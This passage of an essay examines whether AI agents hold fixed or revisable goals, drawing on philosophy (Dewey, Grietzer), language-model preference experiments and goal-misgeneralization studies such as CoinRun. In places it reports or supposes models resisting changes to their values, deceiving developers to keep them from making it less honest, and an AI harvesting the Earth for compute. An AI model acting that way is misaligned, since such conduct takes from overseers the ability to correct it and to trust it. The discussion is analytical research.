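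Herd's objection is decisive for agents that work that way, including every agent that fits the expected-utility model and has a utility function over how the world turns out. It does not settle the question for other kinds of rational agents. Many philosophers think means-end rationality forbids only having an end while refusing the means to it, so a person can comply by dropping the end. The would-be doctor who switched to law school did this, and Dewey's agents do it when they revise their ends. Whether a given AI would do the same depends on how it works, and can't be deduced from the fact that it is rational.

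J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we don't know, and asks which choices are more likely to be rational for her if those desires are drawn at random. Gallow finds some bias towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open, but no such bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. Gallow assumes that Sia chooses by the desires she has at the time, so the result is a consequence of the expected-utility model and cannot be evidence for it.

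Some language models have resisted changes to their values in experiments. This is some evidence that trained agents can protect what they currently value, but a model may have learned such behaviour from human writing without a permanent goal behind it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar point about a test that scores models' responses for signs of instrumental aims such as self-preservation. A high score does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts.

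### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer goes further than nostalgebraist and argues that rational people don't have goals in the usual sense and that rational AIs shouldn't either. In Grietzer's view, people act rationally by taking part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes ways of acting, standards for judging actions, and resources. In a healthy practice, acting well by its standards tends to make more good action possible later.

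Grietzer's main example is mathematics, and the argument draws on an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao observes that good mathematics comes in many kinds, including elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems, and that one kind tends to lead to others. The best work, Tao adds, is part of a larger story and helps to continue it. A mathematician who wants mathematics to flourish therefore contributes mainly by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly", which also applies to promoting kindness by kind means.

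Within such a practice it is hard to separate means from ends. A good proof is worth having in itself and is also a means to later proofs. Grietzer treats the fact that valued things support one another as evidence that each is worth caring about. On a standard view, by contrast, if freedom reliably leads to health and comfort, we should suspect that we value it only for what it brings. But physicists can defend quantum mechanics by pointing to its applications without meaning that only the applications matter.

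Doing good mathematics is usually, but not always, the best way to promote it. A billionaire might offer the field $100 billion if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand, and the division would then do more for mathematics than any theorem. Grietzer expects such cases to be rare. Keeping to the methods of a practice also protects the practice from people who are sure they know where it should go. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would sometimes have reason to commit fraud.

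Grietzer proposes a decision rule for virtues that apply to everything an agent does, such as honesty. The agent adds a score for how honest its present action is to a score for how much honesty it expects in its own future actions. Both scores have upper limits, and the limit for future honesty is lower, for example 3 compared with 10 for the present action.

| Action | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
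|---|---|---|---|
| Give a plain answer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Give a slightly incomplete answer and use the time saved to correct its records | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Deceive its developers so that they cannot make it less honest | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent will give up a little honesty now for the sake of the future, but it refuses to give up a lot. An agent that cared only about the total honesty in its future might well choose the larger deception.

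This rule is itself a utility function and need not change, though participants can refine the standard of honesty, or of good mathematics, as they go. Grietzer concedes that one can describe such agents as maximising expected utility, but with an unnatural-looking function that depends on the kind of action taken as well as its results. He is therefore mainly arguing against separating goals from the means of reaching them.

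Dewey would have liked Grietzer's denial of a sharp line between means and ends, but the two accounts differ over stability. Dewey wanted people to keep revising their ends as they discovered the consequences, whereas Grietzer values practices partly because they last. A government that sets up a secret police to defend democracy may create a power with aims of its own, while one that promotes democracy democratically strengthens democratic behaviour at every level. Dewey might have answered that bad customs also reinforce themselves, as he thought war did, so a practice must also be accountable to people outside it. Grietzer acknowledges that a kind of anti-excellence can spread itself, and relies on general virtues such as kindness and honesty to keep practices from harming one another.

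Grietzer is also unsure where a practice stops. An AI mathematician that opens a programming console is presumably still doing mathematics. It is less clear whether a human mathematician is doing mathematics when taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines, and an AI that harvested the Earth for computing power might regard that as part of its mathematical work. So the safety of restricting an agent to mathematical means depends on what the agent counts as mathematics.

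### Can a virtue produce capable action?

One objection to virtue-based agents is that a virtue describes a policy without explaining how an agent could arrive at it. An agent with a goal can predict the results of its options and search for the one that best achieves the goal, so it can use its intelligence to act effectively in situations nobody foresaw. There seems to be no equivalent procedure for loyalty. A programmer could write down what a loyal friend does in each situation, but the work would grow with the number of situations.

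Defenders answer that a virtuous person does predict consequences, since Aristotle counted practical wisdom among the virtues. Grietzer answers more directly with a rule that gives the agent something to search for, but the rule depends entirely on the scores for honesty, which Grietzer suggests getting from another trained model. The objection is strongest against hand-written rules, because training can produce suitable responses to a huge range of situations without anyone listing them. How well those responses carry over to unfamiliar situations remains an open question.

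AI researchers had a similar argument about plans in the 1980s. Most of them assumed that an intelligent system builds a model of the world, works out a plan and executes it. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system treated each job as a plan and interpreted users' actions as steps in it. It could detect only a few of those actions, so when users misunderstood an instruction, it often carried on as if they had followed it. Suchman compared plans to a canoeist's intended route through rapids. Thinking about the route beforehand helps, but in the water the canoeist has to respond to the current. She argued that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do.

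Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, built a program on similar principles. It played a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks and must avoid deadly bees or crush them by kicking blocks at them. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, explains that Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, for example as "the bee I am attacking", rather than keeping a record of every bee and block. If the bee it was attacking was in line with a block it could kick, it kicked the block. A moment later, the same description might refer to a different bee. The program could therefore chase and escape bees in a way that looked planned, although it had no stored plan or explicit model of the world.

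Matthew Ginsberg objected that a system that reacts to each situation needs a stored response for every possible one. Twenty yes-or-no observations allow 2²⁰, or about a million, situations. Chapman, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, defended Pengi, which did not store a separate response for each situation. It attended only to the objects that mattered at the moment, so it could use one rule for many arrangements of the maze. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, rejected the broader claim that theories based on symbols, plans and representations could not explain this sort of activity.

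Pengi had more serious limits. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Masís quotes, complained that its rules dictated each response and that it had no skill and learned nothing. Its designers had decided in advance what could matter in the maze. If killing bees had stopped being worthwhile, Pengi could not have found that out and taken up something else. In Dewey's terms, it had habits but no ends-in-view. Its success shows that an agent can behave purposefully without a stored plan, but such an agent can still serve the same fixed aims throughout. Today's language-model agents often write plans, and they may use them much as Suchman's canoeist does, departing from a plan when a command fails.

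### Tidy minds and tangled ones

In a 2023 report on AIs that might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, one part represents the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so one could in principle replace the goal without changing the rest. In a messy system, goals are mixed up with heuristics, habits and local drives, and together these produce fairly purposeful behaviour. Humans seem to be messy in this sense.

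Nostalgebraist's wrapper is an extreme case of a clean design, one with a separate place for its goal, but a goal kept this way can still be changeable. Such a system might be easy to redirect, by its developers or by its own reasoning, while a messy system might be very hard to redirect because there is no single thing to replace. A messy agent could also still plan, hide its intentions or seek power, as people do. Finding that a network has no neat internal goal would therefore be evidence that it is not a wrapper, but would not settle whether its ends can change or whether it is dangerous.

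Herd's own work describes how a language-model agent might change its goals by thinking about them. Herd imagines a future model, "SuperClaude", that is well behaved at first, works on long projects and has some lasting memory. To do the work well, it has to check whether each subgoal still serves the goal above it. While fixing a bug for a user, it can ask why the bug matters, and then why it is following this user's instructions at all. The instruction is supposed to be its top-level goal, but the model can see that it follows instructions because training disposed it to, and it may wonder what that training was for. It may also consider situations far from its training, such as what its values would imply if it ran the world. It could reach conclusions its developers never intended and carry them into later tasks through its memory.

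This need not contradict Herd's view that it is irrational to knowingly let one's goal change, because the model in the story thinks it is finding out what its goal has been all along. Herd came to prefer the word "reinterpreting" in many places, but still held that a model could become convinced that its main goal was something entirely different. The man with the suit raised the question of whether that is revision or discovery, though the practical result could be the same for anyone relying on the model.

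A critic of Herd's argument compared following instructions to thirst, which people can reason about but can't reason their way out of, and noted that developers train models very heavily to follow instructions. Herd replied that hunger strikers act against a basic drive because of something they have come to believe. The critic had already noted that nearly all hunger strikers go on drinking. Both points seem fair, since reflection can override a deep disposition without removing it, but nobody can tell from the argument alone how often that would happen in a trained model. Herd makes no confident prediction about what SuperClaude would decide.

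An AI that can revise its ends is not automatically safer. Nostalgebraist hoped that an AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are. Pope agreed about the uncertainty but doubted that humans could persuade an AI much more intelligent than themselves. If an agent is easy to persuade, criminals could persuade it too. An agent can also do irreversible harm while pursuing an end that it would have given up a week later. Nostalgebraist did not claim otherwise, and thought that humans might cease to be the dominant species even if AIs had no wrappers, which "would be pretty bad for us too".

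## Experiments that ask language models to choose between outcomes

Researchers have looked for utility functions in existing language models because people can't tell by argument alone whether a capable AI has a fixed goal. The simplest method is to describe two outcomes to a model, ask which it prefers, and repeat this with many pairs. If one set of utilities accounts for most of the answers, that is some evidence for the expected-utility model.

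### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes. Some were gifts to the model, such as a kayak or $10, and others were public events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Each prompt asked which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, the model would prefer, and allowed only a letter in reply. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times, and they repeated the question with the options swapped. The list contains 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which to ask about, favouring close calls and outcomes with few comparisons so far.

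Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one question to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 1 into about 0.84.

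Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a kayak over $10 69% of the time. Suppose also that every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The horse's mean utility must then be 1.0 above the kayak's, and the kayak's 0.5 above that of $10. If $10 has a mean utility of 0, the kayak has 0.5 and the horse 1.5. The predicted probability of choosing the horse over $10 is therefore Φ(1.5), or about 93%. If the model chooses the horse only 60% of the time, no utilities with these variances fit all three frequencies, and the fitting program can only approximate them.

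Unlike a utility function over complete histories, this one can fail to fit the model's choices. It has about 1,000 adjustable numbers for 124,750 pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, so they could not improve a bad fit by redescribing them. They tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back, and the utilities predicted more of these choices for larger models. But the method predicts only new pairings of outcomes that the model has already compared with others, so it gives no utility for an outcome outside the original 500.

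Preference cycles also became rarer as models grew. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes. The rate for the largest models was below 1%.

### Lotteries and means

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, choices between lotteries determine how far apart two outcomes' utilities are. A random-utility model estimates this from how consistently a language model chooses between the outcomes, so two outcomes chosen about equally often get similar utilities. Lotteries therefore provide a separate check on the estimates. If receiving $100 has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.

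Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility a model assigned to a lottery was closer to the lottery's expected utility in more capable models. This also held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by the chances the model gave them.

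The researchers also wrote 20 two-step scenarios in which a starting situation makes a good or bad ending more likely. The larger the model, the more its utilities for the starting situations reflected the likely endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This suggests that the models valued some outcomes as means to others. However, the models already had information about what usually leads to what, so they did not have to find it out by trying.

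In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The two ways of asking therefore produced substantially similar answers, though the models still only said what they would do.

One experiment bears on whether models protect their present ends. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare them with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. They add that this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The descriptions also gave no reason for the reversal, so an agent with revisable ends might dislike it too.

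### A neutral answer

The most widely discussed results concern the value of lives. From choices between different numbers of people, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons. (Their scoring averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates.)

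Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs such answers in response to how researchers ask. But developers may also have trained the model to call all lives equal, so a ranking might appear only when the model cannot give that answer. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring one country if asked outright. Neither experiment shows which answer would guide the model if it had to distribute medical supplies.

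A language model's answers can indicate indifference even when it is forced to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. They therefore interpreted "always A" as indifference and counted it as an even split, which improved the fit for many language models. But if GPT-4o would still answer "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have a preferential gap, like the agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The jump to $10,000 is too large to show whether it does. Because the fitted model treats a gap as a tie, it can fit the answers well even when the language model's preferences are incomplete.

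The effect of a neutral option also depends on where researchers put it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. Adding a neutral option to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, so the remaining ones matched the models' forced choices in the scenarios much better. When the scenarios had a neutral option, many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the match fell to around zero or below.

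### Changes of wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options. The utilities stayed highly correlated. They also placed the questions after long extracts from software-engineering tasks, and again the utilities hardly moved. This is evidence that irrelevant text does not make these preferences drift. It is little evidence about whether models revise their preferences when given a reason to, because the software tasks gave them no reason to reconsider the value of the outcomes.

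Khan and colleagues found much less stability when they gave five models an international opinion survey. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural outlook. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results considerably, most of all for letters that differed in long-term versus short-term orientation.

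That last finding matters for Dewey's account, in which deliberation can form a preference. A prompt that allows only a one-letter answer gives the model little or no chance to deliberate in writing, so it may measure something closer to habit. But Khan and colleagues did not establish whether the models' written reasons or the longer format caused the changes.

Wording can also reverse a choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 82 models on a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other.

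These results are compatible with the high correlations in *Utility Engineering*. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), questionnaire answers shift with language, format and order, while utilities fitted to many pairwise choices remain stable. A correlation over a list with outcomes as different as an asteroid impact and a free kayak can stay high even if many close choices reverse. An overall ranking may therefore be stable but too imprecise to predict a particular decision.

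### Bets and prices

People's choices are unstable in similar ways. In a classic experiment, one bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. Another offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The two bets pay almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet when they see the two together, but put a higher price on the riskier one when they value each separately.

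Different procedures for eliciting preferences should reveal the same ranking if people already have one. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures put the options in different orders. The essays in Lichtenstein and Slovic's collection *The Construction of Preference* develop the idea that people often construct preferences while answering, using whatever cues are available. Unstable answers are therefore not unique to machines, and they don't show that an agent has no preferences.

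This research supports Whitford's complaint that rational choice theory assumes people have a ready-made portfolio of desires. It offers less support for Dewey's account of revision, because someone who chooses between two bets and then prices one has learned nothing new about either, and a cue that makes the $16 prize prominent is not a reason to want it more.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

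In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that most studies ask models about hypothetical outcomes. They instead had 20 models begin the tasks that the models chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

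The models also chose between questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and nearly always preferred questions that the researchers had constructed from what models wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to train an aversion to tedious work, since many customers want that work done. However, the researchers had no access to the models before fine-tuning, so they could not determine where the preferences came from.

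On the questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. But some weaker models tended to pick the option in a particular position, which produces cycles. Leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. On professional tasks, the corresponding correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues count position bias as incoherence, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifference, so part of the apparent growth in coherence depends on how one interprets position bias.

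Doing the task makes the choice less hypothetical, but each model chose in the first line of its response, before doing any of the work. The researchers also stopped the professional tasks after 300 tokens, without warning the models. The experiment therefore measured which tasks models start, and could not show whether doing the work changed what they would choose to do next.

### Working for a preferred outcome

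A utility function should also influence how hard an agent works for an outcome, at least when effort makes success more likely. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), using five models and 72 possible recipients of donations. They first measured each model's preferences by pairwise choices and by direct ranking. The two orders agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement).

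In separate conversations, the models recommended donations to the recipients they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between preference and advice. They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. But asking which of two charities deserves a donation is very close to asking which one the model prefers.

Slama and colleagues then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. One showed the opposite pattern, though only weakly on the larger set of questions, and two showed no relationship. The researchers found no effect of preference on performance in harder tasks that required a series of actions.

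In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined the gap more closely. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without seeing this promise.

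| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when instructed to, but they did not do so when promised an outcome they preferred. Their response to harmful outcomes shows that they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Those outcomes may have triggered a trained reluctance to help with harmful causes. That reluctance would be a habit and need not depend on how the models rank outcomes.

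A defender of the expected-utility model can reply that the promised rewards were too implausible or too weak. Someone raised a similar objection in the online discussion *do llms have desires*, but admitted that it is hard to make an essay competition a realistic matter of life and death. The reply was that stronger cues would let the models infer what the researchers wanted. Some evidence does link preference to effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence at an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. The link therefore seems to vary with the task, and a utility function that predicts 94% of choices between outcomes can still predict almost nothing about the quality of an essay.

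### The same trade-off in different settings

Under the expected-utility model, the rate at which an agent trades its own gain for someone else's should not depend on how researchers measure it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared these rates in 15 sets of one-off choices and three games. In the games, a model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it had been given. One game involved contributions to a common fund, another the risk of a shared loss, and the third a resource that the players could exhaust.

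Abels and colleagues used the same utility function throughout, with weights for the model's own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment. In fitting it, they also allowed for short-sighted planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous move, so as not to mistake these for preferences.

All three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in any of the games. Suppose a model can give up one token so that its partner gains two. If it gives both players' money a weight of 0.5, the exchange is worth −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it should accept. If it gives its own money a weight of 1 and its partner's a weight of 0, the exchange is worth −1, so it should refuse.

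The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the one-off choices. This comparison is less informative, because some one-off choices involved real measures, such as retiring European emission permits, while the games used abstract environmental units. The money was in tokens in both settings, so the change in how much weight the models gave to the partner's money is harder to explain by a difference in outcomes.

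Explicit instructions did not remove the variation. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the average fitted weight was 0.985 in the shared-risk game and 0.423 in the resource game, where the instruction implied a weight of 1. Still, a model fitted to one game could partly predict choices in the others. The evidence therefore counts against one simple utility function for both one-off choices and games, though some tendencies carry over between games. It does not show revision either, because the models learned nothing between settings that would explain why a partner's money should matter less. Habits that depend on the setting seem more likely, and the word "game" or the presence of an opponent might be enough to trigger them.

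Differences in belief could produce a similar pattern, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measure beliefs separately. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for its decisions to be reasonable. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of disease above 0.2 is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If a new prompt changes the model's probabilities but not this ratio, it has changed the model's beliefs without changing how it weighs the two mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues, the choices in this study were only moderately coherent.

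### Asking the walker at breakfast

Most of the pairwise experiments ask a model to choose between outcomes without having it pursue any of them or work out how to reach them, and each prompt starts without any memory of the last. This is like asking the walker a hundred times at breakfast whether she would rather reach the lake, visit the wood or go home, with her forgetting each question before the next. Her answers might fit a utility function almost perfectly, and they would fit just as well if a ditch on her walk later changed what she wanted.

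Dewey held that preferences conflict before deliberation, and consistent answers are evidence against applying this part of his account to language models. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* show few open conflicts even when they answer with one letter. They may have learned a fairly settled ranking from human writing and later training. But a model could still revise its ranking as it acts, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that it may not pursue that ranking at all.

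Researchers could extend the design of Wang and colleagues to test for revision. A model could choose to alphabetise 160 words, do the work, and then choose again in the same conversation. A second copy would do different work of the same length, and a third would read a finished list without sorting it. If only the first copy changed its choice, that would suggest that doing this particular task had affected the choice. To count the change as revision, the researchers would also need to check that the model returned to its original choice when they corrected what it had learned.

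## Experiments that train a model in one setting and test it in another

An agent's behaviour in training often fits several ends equally well. Researchers can distinguish between these ends by changing the setting so that they call for different actions, then observing what the agent does. They first tried this with small game-playing networks, mainly to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. More recent experiments use the same design to test how far training a language model on one kind of task changes its behaviour on others.

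### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places within its reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

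The agent did pick up some coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and their agent scored almost the same as before, so it was evidently hitting coins that happened to be in its way.

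Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often if it was randomly placed in just 2% of their training levels. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

A rough calculation shows how so few levels could matter. Suppose one policy heads for the coin and always gets it, while another heads right and gets a misplaced coin 55% of the time. If every coin is at the end, both policies earn 10 per level, and the learning algorithm has no reason to favour either. If 2% of the coins are elsewhere, the policy that heads right earns an average of

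0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91

The difference is less than 1%, but it always favours the policy that heads for the coin.

### Corners, colours and keys

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse had to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better in the test, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

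In a second maze experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards had not favoured colour over shape.

A third game contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons that showed how many keys it was carrying.

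Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents gained reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught them. Shields gave protection but earned nothing. Some agents trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still ate more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their behaviour fell between that agent's and what was intended. The agents kept pursuing keys and shields after these stopped being useful means, much as Dewey's diners kept avoiding a food long after everyone had forgotten why.

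### Wrong goal, habit or open question

The coin result has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a fixed but wrong goal, such as reaching the end of the level. It may have no goal, only a habit of moving right. Or its goal may be undetermined, because the coin and the wall always appeared together in training and the agent never had to distinguish them.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to choose an agent's moves and to estimate how much reward it would get. They then put the agent in levels where it could walk through the end wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. But the agent kept going and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. This is evidence against the expected-utility model of this particular agent, because the estimate was the closest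 thing it had to a ranking of situations, and its moves did not follow that ranking. It also makes it unlikely that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The agent could still have had the goal of moving right, but such a goal is very hard to distinguish from a habit.

The maze fits the idea of a wrong goal better. No fixed sequence of moves leads to the top right corner of every new maze, and the mouse often has to turn away from the corner to get there. An agent that reliably reaches it must be doing something more flexible than pressing the same two buttons. However, researchers who later examined the inside of a maze network found that the cheese still had some influence on its route.

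The corresponding test in CoinRun would be a level where the only way to the right-hand end leads left for a while. An agent trying to reach the end should take the detour, and one that moves right out of habit should get stuck. The researchers would need to check that the agent can make detours at all, for example by giving the same level to an agent trained with randomly placed coins.

Further training could reveal whether the agent's goal is undetermined. Researchers could take two copies of the trained agent and reward one for reaching coins in the middle of levels and the other for reaching end walls with no coin nearby. If the agent isn't committed to either goal, both copies should learn quickly. If it already has the goal of reaching the end of the level, the copy rewarded for reaching coins should take longer. Training new networks on the same two tasks would show whether one task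 is harder than the other.

Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several training runs with different random starting points. So although the rewards did not favour the wall over the coin, something about the networks and the learning algorithm did. An agent can therefore finish training with a definite end even if the training data did not determine which end it would have.

None of these experiments tests whether a model revises its ends. Langosco and colleagues' networks had no memory and chose each move from what was on the screen, so they could not have changed their end because of something they had learned earlier in a level.

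### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had a better chance to reconsider. It moved around a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its inputs included its rewards so far.

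The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs contained all the information it needed, but its partners in training had always known the correct order, so it had never had to treat a penalty as a reason to doubt a partner.

This result counts against attributing revisable ends to that agent. It is equally consistent with a fixed goal of following the partner and with a habit of doing so. In Dewey's account, people deliberate when a habit is blocked, but the penalties did not stop this agent from following its partner.

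### Cutting down the trees

In most of these experiments, training ends before the test begins, but Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that kept learning while it acted. The agent earned rewards by chopping down trees in a small grid world that never reset. New trees appeared faster when more trees were standing, and very rarely when none were left.

At first the agent moved at random and seldom hit a tree, so there were usually ten trees. As it learned to chop, its rewards rose. Then it began cutting down the last few trees as readily as the rest, which destroyed the forest in most copies of the world and left the agent with almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it stopped chopping indiscriminately when only one to three trees remained, and the forest recovered. By the end, it mostly left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven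 or more.

If each standing tree produces a new one with a probability of 0.1 per step, the agent can cut an average of 0.8 trees per step indefinitely with eight trees standing, but only 0.1 with one. The agent has to choose between chopping fast and chopping sustainably only once it becomes skilled enough to cut trees faster than they grow back.

This looks much like Dewey's account of conduct. The agent's own actions changed its surroundings, its old way of acting stopped working, and it began to act differently. A defender of fixed ends can answer that rewards came from chopping trees throughout, and that the agent only found a better means of getting them. That seems right as a description of the whole learning process.

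It is less clear what the agent itself was pursuing. Shah and colleagues say that the agent at its first peak had a goal somewhere between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. A copy with its weights frozen then would destroy the forest and learn nothing from doing so, because the learning algorithm made all the later changes. The experiment therefore shows one habit replacing another more clearly than it shows an agent revising an end. In versions of the world where no new trees appeared once the last one was gone, the agent still cut down every tree and could not recover. Dewey's deliberating person avoids such mistakes by trying out an act in imagination first, and there is no sign that this agent did this.

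### What "misgeneralization" assumes

The word "misgeneralization" implies that there was a right way to generalize. In CoinRun, that standard comes from the developers' intentions, since the rewards fitted "go right" and "get the coin" equally well. Shah and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to feedback that is correct but underspecified. Judging an agent by its developers' intentions makes sense for safety purposes, but calling the agent's behaviour a mistake does not explain it.

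The word also suggests that the agent had a goal to generalize. Langosco and colleagues test this formally by comparing how probable the agent's path is if it was pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent was following some mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing something, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. But each candidate reward was for reaching one particular square and stayed the same for the whole path. Like Xu and Rivera's measure of goal-directedness, the test has no category for an agent whose end changes along the way.

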